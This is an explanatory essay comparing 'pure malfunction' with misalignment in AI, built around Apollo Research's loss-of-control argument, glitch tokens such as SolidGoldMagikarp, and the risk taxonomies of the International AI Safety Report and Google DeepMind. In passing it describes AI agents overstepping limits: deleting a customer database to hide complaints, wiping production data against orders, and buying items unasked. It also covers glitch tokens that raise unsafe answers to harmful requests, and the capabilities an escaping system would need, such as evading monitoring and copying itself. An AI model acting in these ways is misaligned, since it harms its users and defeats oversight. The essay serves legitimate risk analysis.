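# Pure malfunction in AI systems, and how it differs from misalignment

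## What "pure malfunction" means

In AI safety, a pure malfunction is a failure in which an AI system stops working as its makers or operators intended, without pursuing a wrong goal. The term comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Much of the field's attention goes to misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from the ones people meant it to have, but AI systems can also fail as ordinary software does, without any goal being involved. Stix and colleagues wanted a separate name for such failures because they think people could still lose control of a powerful system this way after researchers had solved alignment. Their example is a minor failure involving OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

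### The SolidGoldMagikarp failure

When a user asked a language model to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes this and dozens of similar cases. The model responded to some strings with evasions ("I can't hear you") and to others with insults. For many strings, its answers varied between attempts, even at a setting that should have made the output repeatable.

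Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model looks up a row of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and computes with those numbers, not the letters. Engineers usually build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with the smallest units and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, until the list is long enough. The list for GPT-2 and GPT-3 has 50,257 entries. Common words get their own entries, while rare words are split into fragments. Because frequency is the only criterion, a useless string also gets an entry if it appears often enough in the sample.

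Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token) and several other odd tokens to usernames on r/counting. Members of this Reddit forum count upwards together, one number per comment, and the most active have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. The commenters guessed that the sample used to build the vocabulary contained these threads, but that OpenAI filtered them out of the models' training text. Rumbelow and Watkins had proposed much the same as a partial explanation. This is a reconstruction from outside the company, though one commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post offered some support by reporting that 99 of the vocabulary's tokens never occur in OpenWebText, a public approximation of GPT-2's training text.

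A token that hardly occurs in training is a problem because its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, starts out random. Training adjusts those numbers when the token appears in the text, so a token that never appears keeps roughly the numbers it began with. When a user later types the string, the tokenizer replaces it with its single token, and the model receives numbers that correspond to nothing it has learned. The model cannot use the spelling instead because it never receives the letters. The rest of the network computes as usual from this meaningless input and produces a fluent answer about some other word.

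The model also has difficulty printing the string at all. It picks its next token by scoring every entry in the vocabulary, and training has pushed down the scores of tokens that never came next. GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers for reading and scoring (W<sub>U</sub> = W<sub>E</sub><sup>T</sup>, where W<sub>E</sub> holds the embeddings and W<sub>U</sub> turns the network's final state into scores), so making a token improbable as output also distorts its numbers as input. The commenter who pointed this out believed that GPT-3 keeps two separate tables, in which case the input numbers would stay near their random starting values. Either way, the account explains why the model's answer was wrong, but it does not predict "distribute" in particular.

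To count such tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat all 50,257 tokens, and it got a few thousand wrong. They then asked ChatGPT to repeat those in lists of fifty, which narrowed them to 374. They classed about 133 of these as "truly weird". The other 241 were mostly fragments that the model completed into familiar words, such as "bsite", which became "website".

By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT appeared to handle the original strings, and OpenAI has since moved to other vocabularies; a recent one has 201,088 tokens, according to the *gpt-oss* model card. But other strings have caused the same type of failure. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) shows GPT-4 reading that string, probably a piece of another r/counting username, as "jndl" or "JDL". *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analyses 7,895 such tokens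 from seven well-known models and three commercial ones.

The most recent count is much higher, at least partly because of how it was done. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten openly available models and found that between 11.86 and 19.50 per cent failed. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and classed it as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three. On repetition alone the share falls to roughly 7 to 10 per cent, and even that test required an exact match, whereas Rumbelow and Watkins ignored capitals and quotation marks. The two studies therefore show that the problem persists, but not that it has grown. One newer example is "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. A model describes the library correctly when the name is written with a space in it, but describes a fort-building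 game when the space is missing.

Tang and colleagues also list GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 among the affected models, based on user reports. The inclusion of Claude Opus 5 is doubtful. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, got strange replies from Claude by sending the words "see the below" and a dash, and suspects that the model was completing what looked like an unfinished prompt, an explanation that doesn't require an odd token.

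### Apollo's definition

Stix and colleagues define a pure malfunction as a situation in which an AI system "ceases to function as intended, absent misalignment". They add that the term describes cases in which "some previously unknown quantity causes a system error or software failures". The definition has two conditions, which are not equally important.

One feature of pure malfunction is the absence of a wrong goal. Stix and colleagues define misalignment as a system's goals, and therefore its actions, deviating from what its developers or deployers intended. They count misalignment as a kind of malfunction, because a misaligned system also departs from the function its developer or deployer intended for it in its setting. They therefore use "pure" for malfunctions that don't involve misalignment. GPT-3's answer is one of these, because nothing in the mechanism involves an aim that "distribute"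 would serve. The repair that Tang and colleagues devised for newer models also suggests that no wrong goal is involved. They left the model and the user's text unchanged and only split the text differently, replacing the bad token with ordinary tokens that spell the same string. On average, this fixed 85 per cent of the failing tokens. If a hidden goal had produced the wrong answers, splitting the same words differently would probably not have removed them.

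The other condition, that nobody knew the cause beforehand, is harder to take as part of the definition. Once Rumbelow and Watkins had published, the cause was known, but a model that still answered "distribute" was failing in exactly the same way as before, so it would be odd to call it a different kind of failure. Elsewhere, Stix and colleagues write only that malfunctions are "often" unknown unknowns until they occur, meaning failures that nobody has identified and so nobody tests for. This suggests reading the condition as a description of how such failures usually come to light. On that reading, any malfunction that is not misalignment is a pure malfunction, even if somebody foresaw it.

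Stix and colleagues also count failures of reliability as pure malfunctions. Reliability is the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability means little until someone defines failure, states the operating conditions and supplies evidence for those specific conditions. GPT-3 shows why the conditions matter. It could repeat strings of everyday text almost without fail, but it could not repeat this one string at all. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on invalid reasoning, but they consider a system to have worked as it should if it notices a gap in its reasoning and refers the matter to a person.

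### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing divide what people usually call a malfunction into three stages. A *fault* is a defect in the system. An *error* is the wrong internal state that the fault produces when something activates it. A *failure* is the wrong external behaviour that the error causes. A fault can lie dormant for years, and a system can catch an error before it causes a failure, for instance by checking a result against a second calculation.

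In the SolidGoldMagikarp case, the fault was a vocabulary entry whose embedding was almost untrained. It was in the models from the start but did no harm until somebody typed the string. The error was the state of the network after that embedding entered it, and the failure was the model's output, the word "distribute".

Sometimes it is hard to identify any fault. Pan and colleagues describe an AI assistant for maintenance work that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The repair goes wrong, although no single component appears to have failed.

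The car industry ran into this problem with driver assistance and has two international standards for it. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. For example, a camera might stop working, or a bug might make the braking software violate its specification. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. The camera and software might both work as designed, but the car does not brake for a pedestrian because a low sun shines into the lens.

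Most mistakes of a neural network fall under the second description. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow has done its arithmetic correctly, and no line of code departs from the specification, because nobody specified in code what a pedestrian looks like. The network learned that from examples, but not well enough for this scene. But if a hardware defect alters one of the network's stored numbers, or a bug garbles the incoming image, something has broken in the sense of ISO 26262.

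SolidGoldMagikarp falls mostly under ISO 21448, since the tokenizer and the network both ran as built. An engineer could change that classification by requiring every vocabulary entry to occur in training, because the untrained token would then violate a specification. Apollo's definition covers the case under either classification, since a system that breaks and a system that was never adequate both fail to function as intended. The word "ceases" does fit a system that breaks better than it fits GPT-3, which had never been able to handle the token.

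### Malfunction, misuse and misalignment

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on the company's computers, to delete temporary files every night. One night the agent deletes the customer database.

In the first version of the story an attacker has stolen an employee's password and told the agent to do it. This is misuse: a person deliberately employs the system for a harmful end. The agent followed an instruction, and the harmful intention was the attacker's. (ISO 21448 also speaks of misuse, but has in mind something more innocent, such as a driver who relies on an assistance system where it was not meant to work.)

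In the second version, nobody gives such an order. Through training, the agent has acquired the goal of keeping its own record clean. The database contains complaints about the agent's earlier mistakes, so the agent deletes it. This is misalignment, because the action serves a goal that neither the developer nor the company intended.

The third version is a pure malfunction. The agent has only its intended goal, but the file containing the path to the temporary files has become corrupted, and the path now leads to the customer database. The agent deletes what it finds there. The damaged path is the fault, the wrong location in the agent's working state is the error, and the deletion is the failure.

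The database is lost in all three versions, and the command in the company's log may be the same too. The versions differ in what change would have saved the database. Correcting the path would have been enough in the third, but it wouldn't have helped in the second, where the agent would still have had its reason to delete the complaints, or in the first, where the attacker named the target. Real cases are seldom this clear, and critics dispute whether malfunction and misalignment can be separated at all.

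Misuse can also combine with malfunction or misalignment. Stix and colleagues mention it as a possible cause of either; in the example, the attacker might have corrupted the path on purpose. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each model, and the models gave unsafe responses to 23.4 per cent of them. Repairing the tokens reduced the figure to 6.1 per cent. Anyone who sends such a request is misusing the model, but much of the success of these requests depends on a defect that doesn't involve a goal.

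## The view that malfunction would remain a danger after alignment

AI systems could still break down even if researchers gave them exactly the goals people intend. Stix and colleagues argue that once society depends on very capable AI, a single breakdown could be enough for people to lose control, and that we should expect this to happen eventually. The strength of this claim depends on what they mean by losing control.

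### Three degrees of loss of control

They start from two definitions of loss of control that went through long consultations with experts and officials. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, defines it as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research by an international group of experts, defined it more narrowly, as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" with no obvious way for people to regain it.

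An incident can meet one definition and not the other. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything, and an OpenAI agent that bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest one. Neither user could reliably direct the system, so both had lost control on a literal reading of the Code. But regaining control was easy, so neither case meets the Safety Report's definition.

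To find out what researchers usually have in mind, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, with human extinction at the top. They then distinguished three degrees:

| Degree | What happens | Approximate cost | Scenarios (of 12) |
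|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, which people can easily stop | Below $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | Above $1.4 billion, but short of an existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to humanity as a whole, such as extinction | $550 trillion | 4 |

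The lower boundary comes from a 2011 American risk assessment, which counts a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it costs at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. No concrete scenario fell below it, so they infer that researchers don't use "loss of control" for such small incidents, and they then reserve the term for the bounded and strict degrees. The inference is a little weak, because they had mostly selected works about the implications of future AI progress, and people writing on that subject have little reason to describe an accident that costs little.

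They use the degrees to reconcile the two official definitions. They read the Code as leaving out deviations, because it lists loss of control among "systemic risks", which must have a significant impact on the EU market. They read the Safety Report as including cases where people could regain control only with great difficulty. On these readings, both definitions cover bounded loss of control. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, writes in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that regaining control could be expensive or even impossible, which fits their reading.

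The two documents also differ on the cause of loss of control. The Code mentions misalignment, while the Safety Report lists loss of control under malfunctions. Stix and colleagues reconcile the two by counting misalignment as a malfunction. This makes the wording consistent but is not evidence that a pure malfunction can cause loss of control.

The degrees don't help much with that question either. They are meant to combine severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) with persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so a more severe scenario is automatically more persistent on their graph. For pure malfunctions, the two could easily diverge. A system that fails without any goal might do great damage in an hour and then do nothing to stop an engineer from switching it off. In their example of the bounded degree,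 however, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, which looks more like misalignment. They leave cases in which severity and persistence diverge to future research.

### From economic pressure to loss of control

The argument itself has six steps:

1. AI systems will become more capable, and economic and strategic pressure will lead people to use them in high-stakes settings with ever more access and authority.
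2. Society will therefore probably reach a *state of vulnerability*, in which a system has, or could get for itself, enough capability and access to cause loss of control once something triggers it.
3. The trigger, or *catalyst*, is either misalignment or a pure malfunction.
4. Solving alignment would remove misalignment, but not pure malfunction.
5. Nobody can prove in advance that a system will never have a pure malfunction, because people often discover such failures only when they happen.
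6. We should therefore assume that a state of vulnerability will eventually lead to loss of control, unless safeguards prevent it.

Stix and colleagues compare the state of vulnerability to a bomb that has its wires and explosives in place but needs something to ignite it. They expect society to reach this state even if developers are careful at first, because a company that gives its system little access gets less use out of it, and a company or country that holds back may fall behind a rival that doesn't. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, so by that assessment the world had not yet reached this state.

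People can give an AI system the access that would make a malfunction dangerous, or the system can exploit weaknesses in its surroundings to obtain resources that nobody meant it to have. Solving alignment would largely prevent the second, because a system with only the intended goals would have no reason to take what people had withheld. After alignment, the danger of malfunction would therefore depend mostly on what access people choose to give.

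Stix and colleagues also claim that loss of control is implausible without some kind of malfunction, which is true only if one leaves out gradual changes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025), a survey that draws on methods engineers use to analyse accidents, distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Passive loss of control could happen gradually while every system worked as intended. Stix and colleagues exclude such human disempowerment from their report because they consider it too uncertain. Including it would give another reason to think that alignment is not enough, but that reason would be unrelated to malfunction.

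### Why "some malfunction" is not enough

Few people would dispute that AI systems will go on malfunctioning. It is harder to show that a malfunction would cause loss of control. Stix and colleagues write that in a completely safe world, AI systems would have to "function perfectly for the entirety of their service periods". But GPT-3 malfunctioned whenever somebody typed " SolidGoldMagikarp", and this caused no loss of control.

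In the state of vulnerability, by definition, only a catalyst is missing. This closes the gap only if every pure malfunction counts as a catalyst. But then the state of vulnerability is a very strange one, in which a single garbled word could cause more than a billion dollars of damage. Economic pressure gives us little reason to expect this, because hardly anyone would want to deploy a system whose every slip was a disaster. If only some malfunctions are serious enough to be catalysts, the state of vulnerability is much more plausible, but then one has to show that such a malfunction will occur.

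*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's web summary of its full report of the same title, sets a narrower condition. A safe world only has to be free of malfunctions "that could act as catalysts". The summary adds that no one has ever ruled out all relevant unknown failures in a complex technology. That is a good reason to expect failures from AI, but it doesn't show how often a failure will be serious enough to act as a catalyst.

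A calculation shows what is missing. Let h<sub>t</sub> be the chance that a malfunction causes loss of control in year t, if none has done so before. The chance of getting through T years without loss of control is then

S(T) = (1 − h<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − h<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − h<sub>T</sub>)

The result depends on how h<sub>t</sub> changes over time:

| Yearly risk | Chance of getting through 100 years | Chance of getting through all future years |
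|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 90.5% | 0 |
| 1% in the first year, then half the previous year's risk | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, …) | 94.9% | 0 |

With a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, loss of control eventually happens, although it takes almost 700 years to become more likely than not. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, loss of control probably never happens. The risk never reaches zero, and nobody could ever prove that the system was safe, but the yearly risks add up to only 2 per cent.

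This contradicts the conclusion Stix and colleagues draw from their argument, that every deployment is "a roll of the dice" unless somebody can guarantee that the probability of a catalyst is zero. Even if that is so, it doesn't follow that a bad outcome will eventually occur. A die has the same odds on every throw, but engineers can investigate a failure, repair its cause and make the next one less likely.

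To rule out the halving case, the argument must also assume that the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level, or at least that it falls so slowly that the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. The weaker assumption has little practical importance. In the table's last case, loss of control is certain in the long run, but it would take more than 10<sup>29</sup> years to become more likely than not. For the danger to matter to anyone alive now, the risk would have to stay fairly high for decades.

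In support of a lasting risk, Stix and colleagues argue that a system's risk changes whenever its capabilities, access or surroundings change, so society has to face the same possibilities again. If companies keep introducing new systems for new tasks, what engineers learned from the old ones may not carry over. Glitch tokens are a partial example, since newer vocabularies also turned out to contain unusable tokens. The number of systems matters as well. If each of a thousand independent systems has a one-in-a-million chance of causing loss of control in a given year, the combined risk for that year is about 0.1 per cent, and it will grow unless the risk per system falls at least as fast as the number of systems rises.

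These considerations show that the risk could stay constant or rise, but they don't establish that it will. The argument needs an estimate of how likely loss of control is, which Stix and colleagues deliberately don't give. Methods for putting an upper limit on the rate of unseen failures could supply part of that estimate.

### Safeguards and suspension

The advice from Stix and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the claim that safety requires perfection. They call loss of control "suspended" when it could happen but hasn't, perhaps because safeguards are containing the system. They first recommend avoiding a state of vulnerability. If society reaches one anyway, they recommend keeping loss of control suspended permanently through testing, monitoring, limits on what systems can do and emergency plans. They think this is at least theoretically possible.

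But if the suspension never ends, loss of control never happens, and the world is as safe as it would have been with perfect machines. Malfunctions still occur in such a world, but the safeguards stop them from spreading. So h<sub>t</sub> is the chance of a dangerous malfunction multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail to contain it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous malfunction each year, and the safeguards contain 99 out of 100. The yearly risk of loss of control is then 0.1 per cent. Society can reduce this risk by improving the safeguards, even if the AI systems don't become more reliable.

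Stix and colleagues raise a serious problem with relying on this. People may not know why loss of control hasn't happened yet, or even that they depend on a particular safeguard, so a harmless-looking change could remove what was protecting them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes an approach that might help. It would apply to AI the "indications and warning" method used by intelligence agencies, who decide in advance which observable signs would suggest a growing threat and then watch for them. The institute defines loss of control as the operator's inability to prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes, without referring to the system's goals. Monitoring on that basis could therefore detect malfunctions as well as misalignment, but it would have to detect them early, and a sudden failure might give no sign beforehand.

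### What the appeal to precaution adds

Stix and colleagues base their conclusion on the precautionary principle as well as on probability. Because nobody can verify in advance that the world is safe, they say we should assume it isn't.

This adds nothing as a prediction, because the precautionary principle is a rule for acting when evidence is lacking, and adopting it doesn't change how likely an event is. If there is a 98 per cent chance of avoiding loss of control, a government's decision to prepare for the other 2 per cent doesn't change those odds.

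The principle is more persuasive as advice. Stix and colleagues put the cost of extinction at $550 trillion, so a 2 per cent chance of it corresponds to an expected loss of $11 trillion. The $550 trillion is obviously a crude figure, but anyone who takes it even roughly seriously should be willing to spend a great deal on safeguards, whether or not loss of control is "eventually" going to happen. At the lower end of the bounded degree, the same 2 per cent chance corresponds to an expected loss of only $28 million. How much precaution is reasonable therefore depends on which degree of loss of control a malfunction could plausibly cause, which can't be determined from the principle itself.

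The lack of proof that a system will never malfunction doesn't help us decide which systems to worry about, because nobody can prove this of any complex machine. Stix and colleagues contrast two military uses of AI, transcribing archive documents and helping to select targets, and sensibly regard only the second as high-stakes. Neither system can be proven never to malfunction, but a malfunction in the targeting system could do more harm.

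### Unknown causes and familiar failures

The claim that nobody can rule out pure malfunctions in advance relies heavily on their being unknown. Stix and colleagues argue that people can learn what such a failure is, and how to avoid it, only after it has happened. Yet in a footnote they include failures that begin with "reliability issues", many of which are already familiar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice, and notes that developers can make such failures less frequent, though not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. A failure is hardly an unknown unknown if researchers can measure how often it happens.

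Deleting the footnote and keeping only failures that nobody has identified would avoid this problem, but it would exclude most of the malfunctions that AI systems actually have. The argument would then concern a smaller danger than intended.

A better repair is to say that people know what kind of failure to expect but not when it will happen. Suppose a hospital's AI system invents a drug dose in one out of every 100,000 answers. The hospital may know this rate without knowing which answers will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one invented dose in a million answers is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or more than 99.99 per cent. The expectation that the system will malfunction then rests on a measured error rate, which is a firmer basis than the impossibility of proving that it won't.

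The repair makes it more certain that malfunctions will occur, but it undermines the claim that nobody can prepare for them. Because the hospital knows what kind of error to expect, it can have a pharmacist compare every dose with a reference table. A million answers would contain about ten invented doses on average. If the pharmacist misses one in a thousand of these, an invented dose gets through about once in every hundred million answers.

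The two claims can both hold if the unknown part is the route from a familiar error to a disaster. For example, a software update might send doses directly to an automatic pump without anyone noticing that the pharmacist no longer sees them. Stix and colleagues come close to this view when they write that complexity and a lack of time to respond make malfunctions more likely to set off a chain of further failures. This version suits their argument best, because the route determines whether a malfunction causes loss of control. But it also means that much of the danger comes from the AI system's surroundings. An ordinary program that occasionally got a dose wrong could start the same chain, and Stix and colleagues accept that pure malfunctions are not unique to AI.

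### A reply and Apollo's later work

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that Stix and colleagues analyse the loss of control at length without defining control. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people therefore need to be able to choose and revise their goals, and that they need a working cycle of observing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The different parts of the system people rely on must also have compatible goals.

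Alignment meets only the last of these requirements. A sensor that reports false values can break the cycle of observing and intervening even if every part of the system has the right goal. Chin and colleagues also hold that people can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI system gaining any. If the AI software running a town's water supply stopped working and nobody remembered how to operate the pumps by hand, residents could no longer get water reliably, and in this sense they would have lost control. They probably wouldn't have lost control under the Safety Report's definition, because it requires an AI system to be operating outside anyone's control, and this one would have stopped operating.

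This supports the view that solving alignment would not be enough, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming. Chin and colleagues stress that control comes in levels, and that losing it at a lower level doesn't have to mean losing it at a higher one. They think such losses have long been possible. If the failure of a town's water supply counts as loss of control, malfunctions will almost certainly cause it, but loss of control then no longer implies a catastrophe. For the bounded and strict degrees, there is still no estimate of h<sub>t</sub>.

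Apollo's later work on the subject has not filled that gap. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) still describes the *Playbook* as the organisation's most comprehensive public output on loss of control. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026), which traces how automating AI research could lead to loss of control, leaves out pure malfunction. It covers only misaligned systems that are inclined to scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers don't share. Apollo's practical work is broader. According to the update, its monitoring team looks for scheming and also for coding agents that leak secrets or exceed their task, which an agent can do without a wrong goal. The update also mentions that Charlotte Stix led the loss-of-control chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists reliability problems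 and loss of control as separate risks.

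## The view that reliability failures are separate from loss of control

Some researchers accept that AI systems will keep malfunctioning but see this as a separate problem from losing control of them. In their view, malfunctions are a matter for ordinary engineering, in which people find a defect, repair it and test again. They worry about loss of control because a capable system might work against the people trying to correct it.

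### Two risks under one heading

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The part on malfunctions has separate sections on reliability and loss of control. Stix and colleagues relied on the malfunctions heading in the 2025 edition, but apart from that heading the 2026 text gives them little support, because Bengio and colleagues write that their loss-of-control scenarios differ from the unintended behaviour of present systems.

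They name three conditions for such a scenario. The system would need *sufficient capabilities*, such as the ability to deceive people, evade monitoring, carry out long plans and copy itself to other computers. It would need a *harmful propensity*, meaning a tendency to use those capabilities in ways that undermine human control. It would also need an *enabling environment*, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can access and what its operators authorise it to do.

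A malfunctioning system could easily meet the environment condition, since an agent that runs part of a power grid has the same access whether or not its goals are right. It might also have the capabilities. The propensity is harder to account for, because Bengio and colleagues give only two sources for it: a person might direct the system to undermine control, or the system might be misaligned.

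There is a good reason to leave random faults off that list. Bengio and colleagues think loss of control would require a system to combine several capabilities in sequence over a long time. Suppose an escape takes ten steps, and at each step one in twenty of the available actions would help. A system acting at random would get all ten right about once in ten trillion attempts, whereas a system with the goal of escaping would look for the helpful action at each step.

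Apollo could answer that a fault in one part of a system can leave the rest competent. For example, if the corrupted file path leads the agent to the customer database and the database is write-protected, the agent may look for a way around the protection, because it is still trying to complete its task. Its ten steps would then be far from random. But it would be trying to delete files, not to escape, and if its goals are right, it should stop when somebody tells it to.

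Apollo could also point out that the system may not need to take ten steps, because in a state of vulnerability people may already have given it the access that an escaping system would have to gain on its own.

Bengio and colleagues discuss only active loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight, so it is unsurprising that they find a propensity to do so necessary. Their general definition requires only that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If thousands of agents were running hospitals and power stations and a bug disabled the command that stops them, people could cut the electricity, but perhaps only at enormous cost. That would fit the definition without any harmful propensity.

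The word "misaligned" is ambiguous here too. Bengio and colleagues first use it for systems whose goals conflict with people's intentions, and later for any propensity to *behave* in ways that conflict with those intentions. They apply the later sense to a chatbot that threatened a user, because nobody had intended the threat. By that standard, GPT-3 was misaligned when it answered "distribute". Their list of sources looks complete only because this sense of "misaligned" covers nearly every malfunction.

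### Five kinds of reliability failure

Bengio and colleagues list five kinds of reliability failure. Since Stix and colleagues count reliability failures as pure malfunctions, all five ought to fit their definition. Most do, with some qualifications:

| Kind of failure | Example | Does it fit Apollo's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A model cites a legal precedent that doesn't exist | Usually |
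| Basic reasoning failure | A model gets a calculation wrong | Yes |
| Failure on unfamiliar inputs | A model misclassifies an image because the background lighting has changed | Yes, if the model has lost its competence and is not competently pursuing something else |
| Tool-use failure | An agent exposes a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool | Yes, unless exposing the image served a goal of the agent |
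| Multi-agent failure | Agents mismanage a shared resource because their individual incentives conflict with the common good | Only if the group counts as one system |

When a model hallucinates a legal precedent, the lawyer who receives it can't tell whether the cause was a pure malfunction or misalignment. The model might have learned what citations look like but not which cases exist, which would be a pure malfunction. Or training might have rewarded it for sounding convincing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. They offer this as an example of a misspecified goal, which is a form of misalignment.

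Failures on unfamiliar inputs divide in a similar way. The image model in the table simply gets worse when the lighting changes. A game-playing agent, also described by Bengio and colleagues, failed differently. Researchers had trained it to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still find its way around the level, but it had learned to reach a place rather than to fetch a coin. This is misalignment, even though an unfamiliar situation exposed it.

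The multi-agent case fits worst. Suppose ten companies each tell an agent to secure as much computing time as possible from a shared pool, and the pool collapses. Every agent did what its company intended, and none had a wrong goal. The whole group could be called a single system that failed, though nobody may have designed it or intended it to do anything. Multi-agent failures fit much better when the agents share a base model, because they may then share its defects and fail together. Bengio and colleagues mention this possibility but say evidence from deployed systems is still limited.

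People who distinguish reliability failures from loss of control can still consider the failures serious. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions. But a hospital that discovers such errors can withdraw the model, and the model will not resist.

### Mistakes and misalignment at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how the company intends to prevent AI from doing severe harm, defined as harm to humanity as a whole. They distinguish four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems. They separate these areas because each calls for different countermeasures, but accept that a real case may belong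 to several.

Shah and colleagues call an AI system misaligned when it *knowingly* causes harm against its developer's intent. They call it a mistake when the system doesn't know that its output will cause harm the developer didn't intend. They give the example of an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. A milder example is the AI system that took a joke seriously and advised people to put glue on pizza to make the cheese stick.

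They use "know" in a very broad sense. A system counts as knowing the reason for a harm if the reason was *intrinsic*, meaning that it was present in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect the reason, even if the system can't put it into words. A reason is *extrinsic* if it lies in the system's surroundings. For example, a system that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

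This puts the boundary in a different place from Apollo's. The embedding behind the SolidGoldMagikarp failure was inside the model, and a probe could probably detect that it was almost untrained. If the answer had done harm, Shah and colleagues' test would seem to class the failure as misalignment, although Apollo gives it as an example of a pure malfunction. The corrupted file path was outside the model, so the deletion of the database would be a mistake under Shah and colleagues' test and a pure malfunction under Apollo's.

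Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. Their main reason is that mistakes involve no adversary, so standard safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. It has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they admit this is partly because so few harms count as severe. They add that defences against deliberate attacks should also stop accidents. Finally, mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, and many people are already working to make AI systems more capable.

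The comparison with human mistakes is the weakest part of this view. Bengio and colleagues note that AI failures differ from human ones in their novelty, their potential scale, how hard they are to predict, and how readily users trust a confident answer. A defective model might make the same error everywhere companies have installed it, not just in one control room as a tired operator would.

The point about defences is better, but it depends on whom they are meant to stop. A password keeps an attacker away from a dam's controls, but it doesn't stop an authorised AI system from opening the wrong gate. Shah and colleagues also want to treat the AI system as an "untrusted insider", limiting its access and monitoring what it does. These precautions would also stop many accidental errors, so work on misalignment could reduce the danger from malfunctions even if nobody intended it to.

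Shah and colleagues still expect mistakes to become more harmful as AI systems act more independently, often without information that a person would have. For example, doctors pass on important facts in conversation, and a system that reads only the digital records will miss them. Shah and colleagues also name two settings in which a mistake might plausibly cause severe harm. In scientific research, an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. This could have happened with "mirror life", organisms made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules, if scientists hadn't already warned about it. In military applications, competition might push countries to deploy AI despite the risks.

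The military exception brings Shah and colleagues' view quite close to Apollo's. Shah and colleagues expect the risk from mistakes to stay low "as long as we continue to apply" the usual precautions, while Stix and colleagues expect competition to erode those precautions in many other settings. The recommendations overlap too. Shah and colleagues would keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, introduce systems in stages (as developers of self-driving cars do), and use *shields*, which check each action before the system carries it out. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many industries will come to resemble the military.

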